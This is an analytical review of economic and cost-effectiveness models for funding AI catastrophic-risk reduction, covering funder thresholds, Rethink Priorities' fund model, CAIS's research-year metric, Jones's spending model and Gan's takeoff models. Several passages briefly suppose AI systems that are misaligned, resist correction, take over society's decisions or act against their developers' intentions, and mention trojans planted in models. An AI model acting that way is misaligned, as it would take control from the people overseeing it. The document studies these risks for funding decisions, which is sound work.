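A funder can avoid valuing the future anew for each project by setting a threshold, the most it will pay per basis point of risk reduction. One way to choose the threshold is to compare the future at stake with the best alternative use of the money:

Highest acceptable cost per basis point = 0.0001 × L / a

Here L is the number of years of healthy life that a catastrophe would destroy, and a is the number of such years that the best alternative saves per dollar.

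Duffy's time frame covers about 8 billion people for 150 years, so L is 1.2 trillion. If the alternative is bed nets, a is 0.019 and the threshold is about $6.3 billion per basis point. If the alternative is cage-free campaigns, using Rethink Priorities' values for hens, the threshold falls to about $106 million. Counting 10 billion people for 1,000 years instead raises the bed net threshold to about $52 billion.

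The megaproject in the worked example costs about $11 billion per basis point. It fails the first two tests and passes the third, even though its effect on risk is the same in all three. Funders who count only people alive today would calculate L differently, as in Jones's economic model of spending on AI risk.

A funder with a fixed budget can set a threshold without putting a value on the future. It ranks projects by cost per basis point and funds them in order until the money runs out. The last project's cost per basis point becomes the threshold. This method keeps spending consistent but can't show whether the budget should be larger. Other people state a figure they consider reasonable. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post collected such figures and found a median of about 2.2 basis points per $1 billion, or roughly $460 million per basis point. That is stricter than the threshold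 for being ten times as good as bed nets in Duffy's analysis, which is roughly $670 million per basis point.

Thresholds help only if the funder can estimate a project's effect. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to set them, Nuño Sempere considers direct estimates of avoided risk probably too complicated. A precise threshold is of little use for a project whose cost per basis point could be anywhere from $2.2 billion to $109 billion. Funding the projects with the best estimates also favours those with overestimated benefits, which is a problem for every model that ranks interventions.

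### The 2026 Cross-Cause Fund

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among existing charitable funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It uses a new model to decide each fund's share. In 2023 Rethink Priorities had offered donors a calculator but said it did not endorse the default numbers. It now recommends an allocation based on its own inputs, although donors can enter different ones in a companion tool called Donor Compass.

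The new model estimates how much good each fund would do with a little more money and how quickly this declines as the fund grows. The 2023 tool estimated cost-effectiveness at the current margin, which is less useful for dividing a large sum. If AI safety funding starts out twice as effective as animal welfare funding but loses half its effectiveness after the first $50 million, a donor with more than that should support both. The current allocation assumes a budget of $200 million.

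For each fund, researchers estimate effects in six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk. The model then scores the funds according to 14 worldviews. Each worldview combines an attitude to risk with moral and empirical beliefs, including how much animals and future people matter. Rethink Priorities weights the worldviews by how plausible it considers them.

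Rethink Priorities' model limits the influence of the distant future. Five of its worldviews, with a combined weight of 30 percent, exclude effects more than 100 years away as unknowable. Suppose a catastrophic-risk fund scores 1 million on a worldview that counts the distant future and 10 on one that doesn't, while an animal fund scores 100 on both. If the model averaged the scores, the first worldview would determine the result unless its weight were tiny. If the model instead divided the money among the worldviews by weight, the animal fund would get the second worldview's share. Rethink Priorities averages the recommendations of nine methods for combining worldviews, so the result depends partly on its choice of methods.

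Rethink Priorities also reduces its cost-effectiveness estimates for all non-AI work by 40 percent, because a catastrophe or rapid change caused by AI could make that work irrelevant. It chose this figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI laboratories, and wants to replace it with the result of a proper survey or expert panel.

One reader doubted that 46 percent of the money should go to animal welfare when AI is advancing so quickly. Rethink Priorities replied that AI safety would not get much more money even if the discount on other work rose to 90 percent. The discount doesn't change how much risk is acceptable under each worldview. It would also apply to work on biological and nuclear risks, and total funding for catastrophic risks would fall.

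The new model mostly assumes a time of perils, so it doesn't resolve the dispute over continuing risk. Rethink Priorities calls this assumption a weakness and would like to include other paths, such as a constant risk or repeated dangerous periods. The model also can't rank individual AI safety projects, because it evaluates whole funds and relies on their managers to choose the grants.

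## The Center for AI Safety's model of training and field-building programs

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs courses, prizes and conference events, published cost-effectiveness models of seven programs. All seven are field-building programs, meaning they bring new people into AI safety or move existing researchers towards it. The models estimate only how much safety research a program produces, so they contain no probability of catastrophe.

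### The quality-adjusted research year

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work today by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to make them fail). Other work counts for more or less.

| Adjustment | What counts as 1 | Other values in the models |
|---|---|---|
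| Role | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine learning researcher | 10 for an unusually productive one |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a system), 100 for stopping AI from seeking power, 0 for research of little use to safety |
| Productivity | Career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
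| Timing | Research today | 0.8 for research a year from now, 0.64 for two years |
| Staying | Certain to remain in AI | The probability of still working in AI that year |

If an average PhD student spends a year on trojans midway through the degree, that year is worth 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.5 QARYs, before discounting. For a whole career the models multiply the factors at each moment and add up the results over 60 years:

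QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × discount × probability of staying) dt

The benefit of a program is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it. Suppose a group of students would become the equivalent of 2 scientists with a program and 1.5 without it. Suppose also that the average relevance of their research would be 10 with the program and 4 without it. They would then produce 20 QARYs a year with the program and 6 without it, so the program's benefit is 14 QARYs a year.

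### From a stipend budget to a result

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* builds its estimates in stages. One of the programs it evaluates pays undergraduates to do research on machine learning safety. The program has a budget of $50,000. About $1,900 covers fixed costs, and the rest pays for about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each.

| Adjustments included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
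|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
| Career paths and roles | 130 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 900 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 17 | 340 |

The first row uses simple placeholder assumptions. Each student has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do start in two years and work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the program, their research would not help safety. This gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student.

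The second row replaces the 2 percent with estimates for each step in a research career: seriously pursuing technical safety work, getting into a leading PhD program, and finding a job at a strong research institution with or without a PhD. A student who completes a PhD counts as 0.67 scientists on average, mostly because of the small chance of becoming a professor. These changes raise the total as much as increasing each student's chance of becoming a scientist from 2 percent to about 9 percent would.

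The students have roughly average ability, so nearly all of the next increase comes from relevance. To assess relevance, the modellers estimate which topics participants would work on with and without the program.

The benefit falls by 98 percent in the last row, mainly because of discounting. Students who were two years from graduating would need about eight years to finish a PhD. A research career that starts in eight years and continues until year 60 is worth 0.75 years of research today, even if the researcher never leaves AI and always works at peak productivity. The final estimate for the program is 17 QARYs, or 0.7 per student, at about $2,900 each.

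### The ranking

The center compared its programs with two hypothetical grants that pay a researcher to switch from irrelevant work to research on trojans. It also modelled a cheaper version of its workshop and a prize for research on power-seeking AI.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
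| Hypothetical prize on power-seeking | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Hypothetical grant to a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
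| Hypothetical grant to a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

One reader was surprised that a single scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The center assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100, which adjustments for discounting and productivity reduce to 84. With a scientist of average ability, the grant would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million.

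The Atlas estimate deserves particular caution. The modellers couldn't get the fellowship organisers' views on the inputs, though they tried to compensate by choosing optimistic values when they were very unsure. The model also leaves out the fellowship's aims other than technical safety research.

The social comes first mainly because it cost about $15 per participant. Its 150 QARYs come from roughly 300 people, each equivalent to 2.2 scientists on average because many were professors. Their remaining careers are worth about 4.3 discounted years, and the event raises the relevance of their research by about 0.05:

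300 × 2.2 × 4.3 × 0.05 ≈ 140, close to the published figure.

This credits the event with about half a research year for each attendee who stayed longer than five minutes. A reader who looked through the code found that surprisingly high. But the total benefit would be the same if the event had a 15 percent chance of permanently moving one average attendee from irrelevant research to a topic with a relevance of 100, which doesn't seem absurd. That chance would be very hard to check, because even a survey of every attendee would probably show no change.

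The social would also be hard to expand. A funder with a few million dollars couldn't get 29,000 QARYs per million dollars by funding a larger social, and the center suggests running several kinds of program at once. More than half of the social's $5,200 cost is fixed, so a rise in labour costs could leave no money for participants.

### The inputs that matter most

Relevance affects the results most. According to the center, a program's estimated benefit can differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. A 10 percent chance of moving someone to a topic with a relevance of 100 counts the same as a 1 percent chance of moving them to one with a relevance of 1,000, and people disagree about relevance by factors of that size.

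The center got these inputs by asking people who ran the programs what participants worked on and how the program had changed that. It doesn't consider this a robust method. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the modellers assumed that half of the entrants' research was already on trojans and that the prize shifted another 2 percent to trojans. That raises average relevance from 5.05 to 5.15, so almost all of the entrants' useful research after the contest would have happened anyway. The social's estimate would have to be about 170 times too high before the grant to a scientist looked better, but views about relevance differ by even more than that.

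The discount rate mainly affects the choice between students and professionals. The center argues that early researchers have more influence, because one new person can change the direction of a field of three but usually not a field of 300. It also considers a rate of 30 percent plausible, which would cut the value of a career starting in eight years by nearly 80 percent, from 0.75 to 0.16 research years, and the value of a career starting today by 37 percent.

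Other people think the most useful safety research will require more advanced AI systems. Someone who values research 20 percent more for each year of delay would trade one year of research today for 0.23 of a year of research eight years from now, while the center would want six years of research in return. At very low discount rates, the undergraduate stipends become the best program in the models.

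Short timelines are a reason to use a steeper discount. A student in 2023 who needs eight years to finish a PhD would graduate in 2031. About three-quarters of the discounted value of their career would then come after October 2032, when Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system. If AI systems can do most safety research by that date, the student programs are worth much less than the model implies.

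The modellers also varied the costs, the job prospects and the gaps between roles. Among the student programs, only changing the value of PhD students' work moved a result by a factor of three or more, and it did so only for the student group.

The advantage of recruiting other people over doing research also depends on timing. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many new hires at safety organisations would achieve more by founding or joining organisations that bring people into the field. At a 20 percent discount rate, a researcher who gives up a year of research to recruit breaks even with a one-in-five chance of recruiting an equally good colleague who starts at once, stays for a full career and would never have joined otherwise. If recruits need eight years of training, breaking even takes an average of 1.2 recruits.

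### What the unit gains and leaves open

Organisers can check some inputs to a QARY against records within a few years by counting how many participants entered PhD programs, found research jobs or published on safety topics. Nobody can observe a basis point of risk reduction this way. QARYs also make it possible to compare a prize with a summer course without estimating the total risk.

The model still depends on a judgement of how useful the research is. The modellers gave trojans a relevance of 10 and power-seeking 100, which reflects their view of how much these topics matter for safety compared with adversarial robustness. An analyst who wanted a cost per basis point would also need to know how much absolute risk a QARY removes, a question for Gan's models of pauses and compute. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post found $460 million per basis point to be typical. At $2,900 per QARY,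 the stipends would match that figure if removing one basis point took 156,000 QARYs, or about 1,560 years of work by average scientists on topics with a relevance of 100.

If each QARY removes the same amount of risk, the ranking of programs stays the same whatever that amount is. The ranking could change if, for example, research on one topic becomes less useful as more people work on it. QARYs also don't count the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a student who leaves research to write AI regulation counts as a loss.

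The model also omits effects on AI capabilities. The lowest relevance in the examples is zero, so a participant who goes on to make AI systems more powerful counts the same as one who leaves the field. Safety research can also speed up capabilities if it makes systems more reliable and companies deploy them sooner. Defenders of training programs reply that adding equal numbers of people to both fields helps safety more because it is the smaller field. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a program that adds 500 people to each changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Judging programs by this ratio seems too optimistic, because the extra capabilities researchers could also shorten the time available for safety work.

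### What participants went on to do

The Center for AI Safety doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its 2023 forecasts with participants' later careers. In its review of 2024, the center reported that it had supported 77 research papers through its computing cluster and taught 240 people in an online course. These figures measure activity, and some of those papers and careers would have existed without the center's help.

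*Do AI safety talent programmes work* found the same gap in other programs. None of the 17 it looked at had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Those that discussed what participants would otherwise have done relied on the participants' own answers, and only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims.

The largest body of recent evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 49 percent of the 72 alumni who replied had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29 percent did alignment research independently and 1.4 percent worked on capabilities. Only 46 percent of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni with alignment or control jobs could be anywhere from 23 to 77 percent. Some alumni credited the program with the founding of new organisations, including the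 AI safety group Apollo Research, a kind of benefit that a model can easily leave out if it only adds up individual careers.

MATS (2026), a newer analysis published in May, includes a survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025. The survey results are hard to interpret. The outcomes table covers 106 people and implies that 95 percent worked at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives a range of about 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also implies that 81 percent worked at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. MATS treats the survey as evidence about the upper limit of its impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

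None of these surveys shows how many alumni would have become safety researchers anyway. MATS did ask its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might otherwise have done that winter, but their answers are weak evidence of what they would have done in the rest of their careers.

Sempere's essay on funding thresholds suggests comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants, which would be much more informative than simply counting the fellows who later work on alignment. If, for example, 49 percent of fellows later work on alignment, but so do 40 percent of the applicants who just missed a place, the program adds 9 researchers for every 100 fellows instead of 49. Each additional researcher then costs more than five times as much as the simple count implies.

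MATS has enough applicants for such a study. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers. But one cohort would be too small to detect a difference of 9 points, because a comparison of 120 fellows with 120 near misses has a margin of error of about 13 points. Combining four cohorts would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

Researchers would also have to track other programs, since a rejected applicant may get similar training elsewhere. Of 647 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, 139 had taken part in at least one other fellowship. If each fellowship takes credit for a shared graduate's entire later career, their combined QARYs will count the same research more than once.

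## Jones's economic model of spending on AI risk

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safer road or cleaner air is worth the cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies that price to the risk of human extinction from AI. He asks how much of its income a country should give up to lower the risk, but doesn't compare particular programs.

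US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Lowering one person's risk of death by 1 percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth more than a year of national income. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the country could spread that sum over the period by spending 5 to 10 percent of its income each year. The right amount also depends on how well the spending works.

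Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly because people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He grants that the analogy is loose and that nobody thinks 4 percent was exactly right. His main results are selfish, in that they count only people alive today and not the future generations that matter so much in Rethink Priorities' model.

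### The condition for optimal spending

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and mitigation, which means spending that lowers the risk. After a period of T years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person chooses mitigation spending x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

- y is income, and c is the part left for consumption.
- u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings.
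- δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises.
- V is the well-being the person can expect from the rest of life.
- β is a discount factor, which makes later well-being count slightly less.

At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the drop in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this as

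s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, and v is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million makes v about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8 percent of GDP. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but by March he wrote only that it could be optimal.

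This shortcut can never recommend spending nothing, because a fixed elasticity makes the first few dollars extremely effective. The full model uses a different curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk without mitigation, φ is the share of it that money could eliminate, N is the number of people who pay, and α is the effectiveness of their spending. Since α is hard to picture, Jones works with ξ, the share of the reducible risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. A country that spends a share s of GDP for T years eliminates 1 − (1 − ξ)^(sT) of the reducible risk. If ξ is 0.5, one year's GDP eliminates half of it and two years' GDP eliminates three-quarters.

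Jones models well-being from consumption c as u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where ū sets how much being alive is worth and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. He sets θ = 2, so a person who gives up half their consumption values the next dollar four times as much. This keeps the recommended share of spending on AI risk well below 100 percent.

### Calibration and results

Jones chose a baseline and a range for each uncertain input. In a Monte Carlo simulation of 10 million runs, he drew every input independently, with all values in its range equally likely.

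| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could eliminate (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of that part eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The baseline person is 40 years old and has 40 years to live. The danger arrives after ten of those years, so the remaining 30 are worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting at 1 percent a year.

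With the baseline inputs, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk. The simulation gave these results:

| Version | Average share of GDP | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Also counting a future population as large as today's | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
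| Risk anywhere from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The best share of GDP to spend on mitigation is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Starting from the baseline, this happens if spending is a fifth as effective, if it could eliminate only a tenth of the risk, or if the risk is 0.1 percent. When Jones published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he kept the claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases.

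### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

These shares look too high, because the March 2025 model appears to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of only one. In the baseline, a person with $56,000 a year gives up 15.8 percent of it for ten years, or about $88,000 in total. The risk of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life.

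The mismatch arises because the model treats x as a share of income over the whole ten-year period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of consumption. The simple calculation at the start of the paper avoids this problem by spreading the $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives.

If the cost of every year counts, any spending is worthwhile only if

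ln(1 / (1 − ξ)) × φ × δ₀ × 122 > 1,

where 122 is the discounted value of remaining life in years of consumption. In the baseline, the left side is 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 0.42. The first dollar therefore buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best share is zero. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Assumptions | Best share, one year of cost | Best share, ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
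| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Also counting a future population as large as today's | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |

With full costs, the proportion of simulation runs in which any spending is optimal falls from 67 percent to roughly 15 percent. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the proportion falls from 87 percent to about half.

Very large spending can still be optimal in the corrected model, but only with a risk above 1 percent, some concern for future generations, or more effective spending. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the risk has to exceed about 2.4 percent for any spending to be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If all of a 5 percent risk fell within the next ten years, optimal spending in the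 corrected model would still be 8.3 percent of GDP.

### How effectiveness drives the answer

Two hypothetical countries differ only in how effective they think spending on AI risk would be. Both face a 5 percent risk, believe that money could eliminate half of it, and value a life at $10 million. One thinks that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the reducible risk (ξ = 0.5), while the other thinks it would eliminate a fifth (ξ = 0.2).

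| | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the safety bought by the first dollar | $2.12 | $0.68 |
| Best share of GDP, with full costs | 8.3% | 0 |

The first country should spend heavily for ten years and the second should spend nothing. The best share can also fall when spending is very effective, because the country needs to spend less. With ξ at 0.99, the best share is 5.5 percent.

Neither country could look up the right value of ξ. Jones gives no evidence for 0.5, and he accounts for his uncertainty by drawing ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99, which favours high values. If he had instead made each tenfold range between 0.001 and 0.99 equally likely, two-thirds of the draws would have been below 0.1, where the best level of spending is zero even under his original baseline.

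Yet 0.5 is very pessimistic by the standards of people who fund this work. If the risk is 1 percent, it implies that spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would reduce the risk by 25 basis points, at about $1.2 trillion each. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post collected figures that were typically around $460 million per basis point, about 2,500 times cheaper. The model's smooth curve also can't represent a few excellent opportunities followed by much worse ones, because its first dollar reduces risk only 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the first year's worth of GDP. The model is therefore a poor guide to small budgets, and a best spending share of zero isn't evidence that current AI safety work is wasteful. The model also treats all mitigation as spending that takes effect within one period, whereas Gan's models let safety knowledge build up over time.

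### The risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an earlier decision, whether to build the technology at all. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people without help, which is a higher threshold than the usual comparison with the industrial revolution. They calculate the chance of catastrophe as

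p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The four probabilities are that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned system can't be corrected when its goals later prove harmful (p₄). If each is 0.5, the overall risk is 19 percent. The model calculates what risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. It doesn't estimate the true risk.

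Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With an aligned AI in charge, it grows by 30 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the planner's answer depends almost entirely on θ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

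Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which they consider realistic. Well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become, only when θ is above 1. This limits the gain from faster growth.

The 0.28 percent also depends on how far above subsistence the model places people today. In the model, well-being is zero when consumption equals 1, which the paper interprets as bare subsistence. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At θ = 1.5, this gives them 99.5 percent of the highest possible well-being, so unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. If people today instead consume 50 times the subsistence level, the planner would accept a risk of about 9 percent.

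A comparison with the value of a statistical life suggests that a multiple of 50 is more reasonable than one of 47,000. With a multiple of 47,000, the planner values the future at about 14,400 years of today's consumption, 80 times the 180 years that Jones uses. With a multiple of 50, the planner values it at about 420 years.

Growiec and Prettner report the amount worth paying only in the case θ = 1, which they consider conservative. The planner would then give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Because the economy grows by 30 percent a year, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it seems next to Jones's much smaller figures.

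The planner would also give up at least 10 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude from such results that society spends far too little on AI safety. But the planner in their model buys complete safety at a stated price. The model has no counterpart to ξ, so we can't use it to estimate how much safety any real budget would buy.

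### Pricing forecasts of catastrophe

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* also uses the value of a statistical life to put a dollar value on reducing risk, based on forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters put the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2050 at 0.73 percent, which implies about 300,000 expected deaths in the United States. Cutting that risk by 1 percent of its value would prevent about 3,000 of them. At $7 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the post values this at $8.4 billion to the US government, or about $300 million a year.

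The cut is 0.73 basis points, so each basis point is worth about $11.5 billion. The domain experts in the tournament put the risk at 5 percent, which would make the same proportional cut worth about $58 billion. The post's author treats the results as lower bounds because they rest on the assumptions that a catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent of people and that every death comes at the end of the period. The author also hadn't checked the calculations. Like the other amounts based on willingness to pay, the $8.4 billion is the most the government should spend on such a cut, not an estimate of what the cut would cost.

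Adding up individual lives may not be the right way to value extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of the Jones paper, compares this approach with US spending on asteroid defence. She guesses that about $3 billion halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths among 340 million Americans, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, compared with $7.5 million in the Jones model.

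Perhaps people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public can't easily judge whether politicians are spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. The second explanation seems at least as good, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. If it is correct, low spending reflects a political failure, and $0.75 million is a poor measure of what people would want if they understood the risk.

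She also worries about who would pay. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, so other countries can benefit without contributing. For example, few countries outside the United States and Europe spend much on asteroid defence. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own companies might encourage others to take more risks.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. The model treats mitigation as a separate purchase. If a safety rule delays useful products, the lost benefits count against it.

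### Cheaper lives elsewhere

Health charities can save a life for about $5,000, or about 2,000 lives for $10 million. A critic could therefore object that spending up to $10 million per life on AI safety wastes money that could do far more good elsewhere.

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, an essay that extends the Jones model, replies that the $10 million is the value people place on a life, while the $5,000 is the cost of saving one. A government that would otherwise leave the money for consumption should compare the value of a safety programme with its cost. The programme can be worth funding even if lives could be saved more cheaply abroad.

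The reply is correct for that government, but it doesn't help donors who want to save as many lives as possible. As the essay says, they should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply. A one-basis-point cut in extinction risk would prevent as many expected deaths as $4.1 billion spent on saving lives at $5,000 each, so AI safety is the better choice for these donors only if it achieves that cut for less.

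The essay also considers people who are slightly altruistic. It uses spending on life-saving foreign aid to estimate how much countries care about strangers, and argues that they should care as much about strangers whom AI might kill. This raises the recommended spending from 1.8 to 4 percent of GDP. Both figures start from the shortcut formula, which compares one year of cost with ten years of benefit. Correcting this mismatch would lower the 1.8 percent to about 0.2 percent.

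### What the next dollar buys

Another objection is that nobody has shown how much risk an extra dollar of AI safety spending removes. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; "OOMs" are orders of magnitude) converts the Jones results into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, which actually spends roughly $1 billion to $2 billion. But this gap doesn't show that the field could use the money. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. Even with 100 times as many people, $290 billion would come to more than $7 million per person each year.

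Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, writes that adding money to known opportunities is "still very impactful", partly because AI safety gets much less philanthropic money than climate change, which received about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. This is an informed judgment from an organisation that sees many grant proposals, but it isn't a measurement of risk reduction. A neglected field may still have good opportunities, but it's also possible that more money would achieve little there.

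A better reply is that the next $1 billion can be worth spending even if it removes very little risk. The table shows how much it would have to remove to justify the spending.

| Test | Most worth paying per basis point | Reduction needed from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Americans, at $10 million per life | $340 billion | 0.003 basis points |
| As cheap as health charities, counting lives worldwide | $4.1 billion | 0.24 basis points |

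Clatterbuck's range for effective projects was 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. The whole range passes the government's test by a factor of at least 34, but the low end fails the donor's. A government could therefore justify a much larger safety budget than today's on weak evidence of effectiveness, without accepting that it should spend 8 percent of GDP. It would still need some reason to think the projects lower the risk at all, because a programme that makes AI systems more dangerous fails both tests however little it costs.

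## Gan's models of pauses, risk ceilings and compute for safety

In Jones's spending model, a country spends money on safety and gets the full effect within one period. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a government that instead slows AI development so that researchers can build up safety knowledge before more dangerous systems exist. The downside is that customers go without some AI services.

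Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. This paper is the main one of four related working papers that he wrote alone in late 2026. In all four, he discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. He says he checked all of its output.

The models define catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. They cover a takeoff period that begins with an "Automated Coder", which fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The main results count only the danger during this period, on the assumption that an AI still under control at the end would keep people safe afterwards.

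### A lab with three uses for its compute

In the model, a lab divides its compute (its chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them) among capability research, safety research and serving customers, in shares x, s and i that add up to 1. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The lab's total compute K doubles every six months, whatever the lab does.

Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

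dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute used for capability research. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so four times as much compute doubles the speed of progress. The function φ(F) represents AI's help with AI research. With the same compute, progress is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

Safety knowledge S grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × σ × y(s)

- σ is the knowledge gained in a month when 5 percent of compute goes to safety.
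- y(s) is the multiplier for other shares. Moving all compute into safety research means 20 times as much compute, but only 2.7 times as much learning.
- a is the productivity of safety research, which is 1 in the main scenario and lower if research achieves less.

In the model, learning depends on the share of compute a lab uses for safety, not the amount. A lab that uses 5 percent learns as much in the first month as in the eighteenth, when it has about eight times the compute.

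The hazard rate, per month, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is state hazard and the second is step hazard. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, S, halves both. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

State hazard is the danger per month of having an AI with a given capability. It arises because every month of use gives the AI more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes, and comes from the properties of each stronger system that nobody knows yet.

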